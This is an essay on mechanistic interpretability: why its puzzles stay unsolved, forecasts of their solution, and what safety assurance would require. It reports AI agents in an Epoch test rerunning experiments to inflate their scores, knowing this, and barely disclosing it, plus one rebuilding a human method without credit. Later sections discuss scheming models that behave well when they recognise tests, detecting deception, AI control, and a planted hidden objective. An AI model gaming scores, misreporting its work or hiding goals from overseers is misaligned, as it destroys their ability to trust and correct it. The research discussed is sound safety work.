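Modular addition has a known correct answer for every input, so Nanda and colleagues could check their explanation on all 12,769 pairs. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder against. Attention sinks have no correct answer in this sense, but the effect is very large and easy to measure, so researchers could argue about what sinks were for without first agreeing on whether a given head had one.

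Both effects also appear in models small enough to retrain many times. Power and colleagues' experiments ran on a single graphics card, and each of Barbero and colleagues' passage-length runs took at most a day on one. Researchers could therefore easily change a suspected cause and see what happened. Being able to state the questions exactly also helped. "Do sinks form if the weights don't have to add up to 1?" has a yes-or-no answer, while the answer to "Are features the fundamental units of networks?" depends on what counts as a feature.

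These advantages don't guarantee quick progress, as modular multiplication shows. Power and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that multiplication modulo a prime can be rewritten as addition. With a modulus of 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 6 × 4 becomes 3³ × 3⁴. Adding the exponents modulo 6 gives 3¹, so the answer is 3.

In 2024, researchers who looked inside networks trained on multiplication found a confusing mixture of all frequencies, and the networks seemed to use a less interpretable algorithm. In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* reported that the mixture appeared because the numbers were listed in their usual order. With the numbers listed by exponent instead, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding exponents. The models were tiny, the correct answers were known and the essential hint was in the original paper,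 but finding the algorithm still took more than four years.

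## Why some puzzles last longer than others

Researchers quickly proposed explanations for most of the five puzzles. The time it took to test those explanations varied much more.

| Puzzle | First clear statement | Leading explanation | Test on real networks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons | March 2020 | Superposition, March 2020 | October 2026, by retraining InceptionV1 | Disputed; the test went against superposition in that network |
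| Dark matter | 2024 | Several candidates since 2024, none agreed | Partial tests, 2024 to 2026 | Unexplained |
| Branch specialization | April 2021 | Feedback loop, April 2021 | None | Fits known cases, with one correct prediction |
| Modular addition | January 2022 | Rotation algorithm, January 2023 | January 2023 | Nearly complete for one network; general theory unfinished |
| Attention sinks | September 2023 | Softmax, September 2023 | October 2024 | Cause survived intervention; purpose debated |

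The table lists only puzzles, so it leaves out sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are an attempted solution to polysemanticity. SAEs did create a new puzzle called dark matter, the part of a model's activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct.

In three of the five cases, the leading explanation appeared in the same publication as the first clear statement of the puzzle. A decisive test came 13 months later for attention sinks and more than six years later for polysemantic neurons. Nobody has yet tested the feedback loop in a full-sized network.

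A cause that explains the delays should be present in the three slow cases and absent from the two quick ones. The next table applies this check to seven possible causes. Some entries are debatable, and five hand-picked puzzles are enough to rule out simple explanations but not to prove one.

| Possible cause | Polysemantic neurons | Dark matter | Branch specialization | Modular addition | Attention sinks |
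|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer to check against | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Key terms undefined | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Explanation accepted on a few examples | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Instruments distort the pattern | Probably | Yes | No | No | No |
| Measures reward the wrong thing | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Field changed models early | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
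| Too few people | No | No | Yes | No | No |

No single cause has the right pattern. Undefined terms come closest.

### Known answers

Researchers could check every sum in modular addition, but they found the cause of attention sinks without any such answers.

Knowing the correct outputs for a task isn't enough to work out how a network produces them. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that the Alignment Research Center trained on algorithmic tasks whose correct outputs are known. The largest that Hilton and his colleagues believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Size isn't the main obstacle, because researchers did understand the modular addition network, which was far larger than any of these. It happened to use a regular algorithm that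 people already knew from trigonometry.

### Vague concepts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of a feature and little theory to build on. Nearly 30 researchers wrote it, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, among others. The paper also calls sparsity a poor proxy for how interpretable a description is, which matters because SAE training rewards sparsity.

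The lack of a definition of a feature directly affects work on dark matter, because nobody can say how many features a dictionary has missed, or whether the remaining error consists of features at all. It also affected work on polysemanticity. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, people tended to conflate polysemanticity with superposition, so each new polysemantic neuron looked like further evidence for superposition.

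The term "circuit" has similar problems. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), the blogger CarolusRenniusVitellius set out to explain how circuits compete during training, and assumed that where one circuit ends and another begins was a detail to settle later. The blogger came to think that question was the deep source of confusion.

However, young sciences often start with messy concepts, and Sharkey and colleagues accept that a confused concept can still be useful. Biologists were mapping the order of genes on fruit fly chromosomes in 1913, forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have similarly argued that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed benchmarks.

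The gene example also suggests that a vague definition does harm when the results depend on how researchers fill it in. The fruit fly researchers didn't need to know what a gene was made of to count how often two traits were inherited together. Similarly, researchers have used different thresholds for what counts as an attention sink, but this made little difference to the softmax experiment because the effect was so large. But the number of features SAE researchers find depends on the dictionary size and sparsity penalty they choose, and these choices take the place of the missing definition of a feature.

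### A few striking examples

The idea of superposition entered the field through a single example, a car circuit. Cammarata believes that examples like this convinced much of the field, himself included, that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily.

But the account of modular addition also began with very few networks. Five months later, Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks seemed to use a different algorithm, and the resulting debate improved the theory. Early evidence is normally thin, but research on polysemanticity went wrong because most later work built on superposition instead of checking it. Training an SAE assumes that the neurons need untangling, and getting a good dictionary doesn't confirm that assumption.

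This cause doesn't fit dark matter, because researchers have never settled on one explanation. It only partly fits branch specialization. Voss and colleagues carefully described just one curve branch, but so few people followed up that it's hard to say the field accepted anything.

### Instruments that distort

The images that researchers generated for InceptionV1's neurons probably made the neurons look more mixed than they are. A research method can also make neurons look more meaningful than they are, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found with questions about capital cities.

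Setting neurons to zero can make them seem to hold knowledge that they don't. For each question about a country's capital, Yavuz selected the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrased questions. These results would usually count as evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals. But giving them the values they take on questions about other countries changed nothing. Their output is nearly constant, and the model apparently relies on that constant whatever the question is.

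Some puzzles may last because of how researchers look at the network. They missed a simple algorithm for modular multiplication for four years because they listed the numbers in their usual order. Dark matter also depends on the tool used, since it is by definition what that tool fails to explain. This explanation doesn't fit branch specialization, which is still an open puzzle even though anyone can read a neuron's branch directly from the network's design.

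### Measures that reward the wrong thing

Poor measures mostly affected sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The usual loss scores make SAEs look better than they are. Bushnaq (2024) illustrated the problem in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* by pointing out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

Partly random SAEs score almost the same as trained ones on other common measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built SAEs whose latents had either random directions or random activation patterns.

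| Measure | Trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Researchers could improve these scores for years without finding any more of the model's own features. Work on circuits has a similar problem. Circuit-search methods select particular connections between components, but researchers often test the result with all of the selected components' outgoing connections left in place. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

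One remedy is to build artificial data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this at a large scale and scores an SAE by how closely its directions match the true ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the data to test SAE benchmarks. It compares 35 SAEs with versions that have random weights or shuffled directions, and with a "perfect oracle" that has the right directions and values for 4,096 of the 16,384 features. A benchmark that ranks the shuffled version near the oracle isn't measuring whether an SAE found the features. This is a sensible check, but its value depends on how closely the artificial features resemble real ones.

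Bad measures can't explain the slow progress on branch specialization, where there was hardly any measuring at all.

### Moving on early

Many researchers moved from image models to transformers around 2021, as Elhage and colleagues did, which could explain why some puzzles lasted. The explanation fits branch specialization best, because ordinary transformers don't have the kind of branches found in the earlier image models. It also fits polysemanticity, since the cat-and-car neuron remained the textbook example after most researchers had stopped working on the network it came from.

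New models also helped. Attention sinks became a practical problem only when people tried to run chatbots on endless conversations, and Cammarata's legible version of InceptionV1 relies on later advances in architecture. But puzzles last longer when researchers move on to new models before anyone has run the decisive experiment.

Puzzles can also last longer because researchers change their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with regular empirical checks on progress. The change may well be good for safety, but it leaves fewer people working on the old puzzles.

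A shortage of researchers explains why branch specialization remains unsolved, but it explains few of the other puzzles. There are well over a hundred studies of SAEs, for example, yet dark matter is still unexplained. Hilton thinks the more ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormously complex ones.

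### Several explanations that all fit

Another cause, non-identifiability, affects both quick and slow puzzles. An explanation is non-identifiable if the evidence supports an incompatible explanation equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) gives a small example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If someone deletes B, the output is still always right, so A alone seems to explain the network. But B alone explains it just as well, and preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help because both have one unit.

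Changing single units in the intact network does help. Forcing A to 0 still leaves an output of 1 when the input is 1, because B transmits it. If A alone determined the output, the output would always be 0. Only the explanation that includes both units fits the results.

Trained networks have many competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it might check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

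The researchers tried every possible circuit within the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network that matched them, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. All 159 had passed intervention tests, so these tests, which were the remedy in the smaller example, aren't always enough to single out one explanation.

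Larger networks made this worse. The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. But the number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to about four. Perhaps a network that learns more tasks allows fewer rival explanations, in which case these tiny networks exaggerate the problem.

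Yavuz looked for rivals in language models. Cammarata's team at Goodfire had asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was "Scar". After they removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz ran similar experiments on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using questions with an intermediate step, such as working out which country the Eiffel Tower is in before naming that country's capital. For each question, Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to the values they take when the model is asked only for the intermediate step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

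Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model was unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results. A claim that particular neurons produce an answer is therefore often one of several equally good claims.

### Does it matter if explanations aren't unique?

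Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that having rival explanations of a model doesn't matter, so long as an explanation predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is fine if the rival explanations agree about every case someone cares about. The explanations of the network that computes XOR agree on ordinary inputs, but can differ on what would happen if part of the network failed.

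In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. If so, researchers can rank explanations, which is valuable, but different explanations can still score equally well.

Another reply is that the rivals may describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models for the task of copying a token that had appeared earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but each also worked on the other kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. When the researchers ran the same tests on models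 known to use two separate mechanisms, the tests detected the difference.

Mahale (2026) answers this reply with a harsher test in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour happens and how many parts are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

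Much of this disagreement comes from the circuits' different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers were responsible, the disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits disagreed 38% of the time, so the method does find something. But the circuits had almost no functional agreement beyond chance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are different forms of a single computation.

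Both results may be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method on different inputs, while Mahale varied the method and its settings. Circuits found in the same way may be interchangeable even if circuits found in different ways aren't. Each result comes mainly from one narrow task in small models, so we can't safely generalize either one to large models.

Non-identifiability doesn't explain why some puzzles were solved faster than others, because modular addition had it too. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both give correct sums, but Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart because the Pizza's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, while the Clock's does not. For polysemantic neurons, researchers spent years collecting observations that superposition and its rival explanations predict equally well.

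### Neglected, misdescribed and hard problems

The age of a puzzle is a poor guide to how much work remains, because delays come from different kinds of problem.

Branch specialization looks neglected, so we can infer almost nothing about its difficulty from the five years it has stayed unsolved. Progress on problems like this could be much faster with more people working on them, or with AI agents, which Tigges and colleagues already use to run experiments on neurons. If most open puzzles are neglected, the field could move much faster than it has so far.

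Researchers misdescribed the modular multiplication puzzle. The pattern they were trying to explain came from how they had listed the numbers. Polysemantic neurons may be a much bigger example of this mistake. If Cammarata is right, the field spent six years asking how networks separate unrelated concepts that they had mostly never mixed together. Linsefors still expects superposition in the residual stream, but even she doubts the concept is very useful in practice.

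Progress on a misdescribed problem tends to come in jumps. More people and compute help little until someone finds a better description, which can then help solve the problem quickly. This makes progress difficult to forecast, since nobody knows which of today's puzzles are misdescribed. A new description can also reveal a harder problem. Even if single neurons turn out to be readable, researchers still have to explain how thousands of them work together.

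Dark matter is the best candidate for a hard problem. Researchers have tried larger dictionaries, better encoders and separate channels for dense signals, but a substantial error remains. For hard problems, past speed is a better guide to future speed, and adding people helps less because progress requires a new idea. The 432-parameter network may also be hard, though far fewer people have tried to understand it.

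It's often difficult to tell a hard problem from a misdescribed one before someone solves it. One sign of a bad description is that the results change with arbitrary choices. Dark matter is ambiguous by this test. The size of the error follows smooth curves as dictionaries grow, as one would expect of something real, but the dictionaries themselves change with the random seed. If a better method replaced SAEs, dark matter might stop being a question.

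## What rate of progress the histories suggest

The five histories give only a rough estimate of how soon researchers might solve the open puzzles, but the estimate shows which assumptions matter most.

### A constant rate

The simplest model gives every open puzzle the same chance of a solution each year, however long it has been open. The rate is the number of puzzles solved divided by the total number of years the puzzles were open. The chance that researchers solve a given puzzle within t years is then

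chance = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

By December 2026, the puzzle of polysemantic neurons had been open for 6.75 years, branch specialization for 5.67, and dark matter for 2.42 (counting from Olah's July 2024 note). Attention sinks took 1.08 years to solve, and modular addition took one. That makes two solutions in 16.9 puzzle-years, or 0.118 solutions per puzzle per year. At that rate, the average wait for a solution is about eight and a half years.

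Some forecasts put very powerful AI about three years away, which makes three years a useful horizon. Each of the three open puzzles has a 30% chance of being solved in that time. If the puzzles are independent, the chance of solving all three is 0.30³, or 2.7%, and the chance of solving at least one is 66%.

Two solutions in 16.9 puzzle-years are very little data, so the 95% range for the rate is wide, from 0.014 to 0.43 solutions per puzzle-year. If the true rate were at the bottom of this range, the chance of seeing two or more solutions would be 2.5%, and if it were at the top, the chance of seeing two or fewer would also be 2.5%.

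| Time allowed | All three solved, at 0.014 a year | At 0.118 | At 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | under 0.01% | 2.7% | 38% |
| 5 years | 0.03% | 8.9% | 69% |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 33% | 96% |

The 2.7% estimate also depends on treating the middle rate as known. The same rate applies to all three puzzles, so a higher true rate would raise the chance of solving all three by more than a rate lower by the same amount would reduce it. Averaging over all possible rates, weighted by how well each fits the record, gives 9%.

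### What counts as solved

Changing the status of a single puzzle has a large effect.

| Assumption | Solved | Puzzle-years | Rate | Chance of solving all the open puzzles within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition is still open | 1 | 20.8 | 0.05 | 0.03% (four puzzles) |
| Two puzzles are solved | 2 | 16.9 | 0.12 | 2.7% (three puzzles) |
| Polysemanticity was solved in October 2026 | 3 | 16.75 | 0.18 | 17% (two puzzles) |

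Counting polysemanticity as solved raises the chance about sixfold. Much of the increase comes from having one fewer puzzle left, which would raise the chance to 8.9% even at the old rate, and the rest comes from the higher rate.

Two results support counting the puzzle as solved. The last layer of Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became legible without any extra neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in a language model rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. But researchers disagree. One called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history, while others were unconvinced, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). It seems reasonable to call the puzzle solved for InceptionV1 but not yet for language models, where Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits.

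There is also a case for the stricter count in the first row, because the general theory of modular addition is still unfinished.

Solutions can also turn out to be wrong, which the model does not account for. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda gave the example of a well-known paper on editing what a language model knows. The researchers got a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. The edit appeared to have replaced the stored fact, but later work suggested that it had added a much stronger copy of the new fact and left the old one in place. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". Anyone who had counted fact storage as a solved puzzle would have had to reopen it.

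### Five hand-picked puzzles

The two solved puzzles are in the sample because researchers solved them quickly, and the other three because they have lasted. The ratio of solved to unsolved puzzles therefore depends partly on how the puzzles were selected, and the 95% range does not account for this. Modular multiplication, which was open from January 2022 to June 2026, would be an equally fair choice. Adding it gives three solutions in 21.3 puzzle-years, which raises the chance for the three open puzzles from 2.7% to 4.1%. Adding a few more neglected puzzles like branch specialization would lower it again. Nobody has a complete list of the field's puzzles to sample from.

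The puzzles are also linked. A better account of how networks store information could solve both polysemanticity and dark matter. If those two could only be solved together, the chance of solving all three puzzles within three years would be 8.9%. If all three could only be solved together, that chance would be 30%, but the chance of solving none would rise from 35% to 70%.

The assumption of a constant rate is probably wrong too. Both solutions came within 13 months of the puzzle's first clear statement. The first 13 months of all five puzzles add up to 5.3 years of open time, which gives a rate of 0.375 solutions a year. The puzzles were open for another 11.6 years in total after that, with no solutions. If the rate were constant, both solutions would come this early only about one time in ten.

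A likely reason is that easier puzzles are solved first, so the ones that remain are harder than average. In that case, only the 11.6 years without a solution are relevant to the open puzzles. Those years are consistent with any rate from zero to about 0.26 a year. At a higher rate, the chance of at least one solution in that time would have been over 95%. Even at 0.26, the chance of solving all three within three years is only 16%. This argument is weaker if polysemanticity counts as solved, because it would then have been solved after more than six years.

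### More researchers

The field is much larger than it was when most of these puzzles began. Wiblin said in July 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda put the number at a couple of hundred. The signs of growth in 2026 are more about money than headcount. The Information reported talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, which suggest that a leading lab now sees commercial or strategic value in this work.

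If "a handful" means ten people in July 2020 and the field had 200 in July 2025, it grew 82% a year. At that rate, it would have about 470 people by December 2026. The effect on the estimate depends on how much extra people speed up solutions. In the middle row of this table, doubling the rate of solutions takes four times as many researchers.

| Effect of headcount on the rate | All three solved in three years, if growth stops | If growth continues |
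|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Rate rises with the square root of headcount | 14% | 34% |
| Rate rises in proportion to headcount | 36% | 91% |

The bottom row looks too optimistic. Measured by headcount, about three quarters of the effort in the record came after October 2024, when Gu and colleagues ran the decisive experiment on attention sinks. That later effort produced no further solution, unless polysemanticity counts as one. If progress were proportional to headcount, the chance of both solutions falling in the first quarter of the effort would be only about 6%.

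The field's total headcount is also a poor measure of effort on these puzzles. Most of the new researchers never worked on branch specialization, while dark matter has had plenty of attention. A better calculation would count the people working on each puzzle. The field's growth is also not certain to continue. Nanda argued in the same interview that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research.

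Money has a similar limit. It can pay for larger dictionaries and more training runs, which help when researchers already know what to test, but they have not been enough to explain dark matter.

### AI agents and the example of mathematics

AI could increase the amount of research much faster than hiring does. It already helps with work that is too repetitive for people. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and one person spending ten minutes on each would need over a hundred working years. Tigges and colleagues gave this job to agents. For their safety tests, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose relevant neurons, based on the text that activated each neuron and its effect on the output. Cammarata expects researchers to test explanations of circuits "at agentic scale" too.

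This removes a bottleneck, but labelling is only part of the work, and it is unusually easy to check because researchers can test whether a description predicts when a neuron fires.

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can speed up a field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The recent rate is at least 68 times the average for those 34 years. The resolved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with internal Claude models. In the model used here, 32 of 100 in half a year is a rate of 0.77 per problem per year. If the three interpretability puzzles were solved at that rate, the chance of solving all of them within three years would be 73%.

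Interpretability may not speed up this much, because mathematicians can check a proof far more easily than interpretability researchers can check an explanation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Of these results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When checking is that easy, the model's failure on about nine problems out of ten matters little, because people can discard the failures and keep the proofs.

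Explanations of neural networks have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Leech and colleagues note that even in mathematics, people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. In interpretability, writing that statement often takes most of the effort. For example, "find the features this dictionary missed" becomes a precise task only once someone defines "feature".

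### When agents do the research themselves

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

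On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced this to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better, even though their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

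Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 started to implement it, got several bad results and gave up. This suggests that agents struggle both to come up with research ideas and to carry them out.

The test covers one method and a few models, and stronger models have come out since. But the task had a clear numerical score, so the result casts some doubt on the idea that AI will succeed wherever success is measurable. A score from a training run is noisy, so an agent can raise it by luck, which is impossible with a formal proof. Most interpretability experiments are more like training runs. An agent that retrained a sparse autoencoder with different random seeds and reported only the best dictionary would be making the same mistake, and readers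 would find it harder to notice.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies of open-ended research in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced. Two cases cannot establish a trend. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

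Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is confident that AI will automate much of engineering. But in a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he accepted that there was little evidence of AI contributing paradigm-shifting insights. He was discussing an essay from May 2026, before most of the recent results in mathematics. Those results make it hard to argue that AI cannot find any deep new ideas. But AI may still be poor at noticing when researchers in a field are asking the wrong question, which may be the most important skill in interpretability.

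### What agents could do for each puzzle

Branch specialization is the easiest of the three to hand over to an agent. The experiment with planted line detectors has a clear result, and an agent could run it hundreds of times with different starting weights. People would still need to check that the agent reported every run, but they would not need to settle any difficult conceptual questions first.

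For polysemantic neurons, agents can run the experiment with invented facts and look for offshoots forming during training. But they would still need the control with randomly paired jobs, because whether two jobs are "related" is partly a human judgement.

Progress on dark matter is harder to check than it looks. The reconstruction error is a number, but a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation, as the tests on synthetic data showed. An agent told to reduce the error would probably succeed to some extent, since AI is good at that kind of optimisation. The open-ended part of the puzzle is deciding what a correct description of the activations would be.

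A final estimate gives the puzzles different rates. Suppose AI brings branch specialization up to the recent rate in mathematics, which would give it a 90% chance of being solved within three years, while polysemantic neurons and dark matter stay at the historical rate, which gives each a 30% chance. The chance of solving all three is then 8%. If polysemantic neurons speed up as well, it is 24%. Even if both of those puzzles were certain to be solved, the chance of solving all three would be only 30%, because dark matter would still be at the historical rate. Faster experiments may do little to improve the chance for dark matter until someone works out what a correct dictionary is.

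## What high-stakes assurance would require of interpretability

Dark matter may stay unexplained for years, and how serious that is depends on what people want interpretability for. The least demanding use is to suggest hypotheses that researchers test in some other way, so a wrong suggestion only wastes time. Explaining a known incident is harder, because several explanations may fit and only one may lead to the right fix. An alarm based on interpretability has to work on conversations that nobody has examined yet, with few enough false alarms that people keep responding to it. The most demanding use is certification, which means showing that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden goal.

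### Three million clean trials

Developers mostly judge a model by how it behaves in tests. If it fails each trial with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%. This takes about 3/p trials, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers need just under three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one trial fails.

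It is affordable to test a system on three million short conversations, but not on three million day-long agent tasks. A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high, because a system that handles a billion requests a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

The trials must also be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the model. Three million variations on 3,000 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials, which would show only that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. A model that recognises tests is a worse problem. Suppose a scheming model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Only 30,000 of the three million trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound weakens to one in 10,000. In practice, testers don't know what share of the tests the model recognises,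 so they can't calculate a bound.

### What looking inside could add

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that better interpretability could help set bounds on a model's possible errors. Currently, developers can find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, he writes, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

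This could work because a fact about a model's structure can cover many inputs at once. Suppose researchers show that a model deletes files only when a certain internal signal exceeds 1, and that no input of a given kind can raise the signal above 0.6. That rules out deletions for all inputs of that kind, including ones nobody has tried and ones the model would recognise as tests.

But the argument fails if the model has a second route to deleting files, so researchers must know they have found every route. High average coverage isn't enough. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so an explanation that covered 99.99% of them would leave out about 130. Those could still matter, since 40 neurons handled 100 features in the toy models of superposition.

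### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability has problems as fundamental as those of behavioural tests. Many people, once including Nanda, had concluded that interpretability was a realistic way to detect deceptive AI reliably, or even the only way, because faking an internal computation seems much harder than giving reassuring answers. He suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he did not expect any current line of research to achieve this for superintelligent systems.

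Some of Nanda's reasons are familiar from sparse autoencoders. The tools miss things, and there is no ground truth to check an explanation against. He adds that models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their cleaner structure. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

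Nanda's most important reason is that proving a negative is hard, since researchers who find no deceptive circuit may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%. He is less confident about what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve, and explicitly allows that they might succeed.

He still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several. Linear probes use so little compute that they can run on every conversation and flag suspicious cases for a slower check, such as a second model that reads the first one's written reasoning. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

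A made-up example shows how the layers could work together. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and a probe catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, far too many for people to read. A second check with the same error rates would narrow these to about 90 dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, provided its errors were independent of the probe's. If it made the same mistakes as the probe, it would not remove any of the harmless ones. This is why Nanda values interpretability even where it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it makes different mistakes.

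### Replies to Nanda

One commenter proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Incomplete coverage would then make the model less capable rather than less safe. With current tools, the loss of capability would be large, as it was when OpenAI inserted a sparse autoencoder at a single layer of GPT-4. Nanda also replied that running only an autoencoder's reconstruction might not remove the deception, because the reconstruction can carry information that nobody has understood, for example in the exact values of its latents.

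Another commenter thought that auditors need much less than a full inventory of a model. They reasoned that a nearly aligned model will either deceive its developers or help them align its successors, so auditors only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation to the next. Certification would then be closer to an alarm for rising deception. But measured deception could also fall because newer models are better at evading the measurement.

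Others thought Nanda was too optimistic about the alternatives. Asking a model about its goals works well in research, one wrote, but companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, which could make the answers less informative than the model's internals. An AI control researcher expected future models to reason in ways that people can't read. AI control tries to keep AI safe even if it is scheming, and its researchers therefore prefer safeguards based on what a model is unable to do. This approach doesn't require reading the model's intentions, but it gets harder as models become more capable.

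### A planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective they had planted in a model. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five without being trained to.

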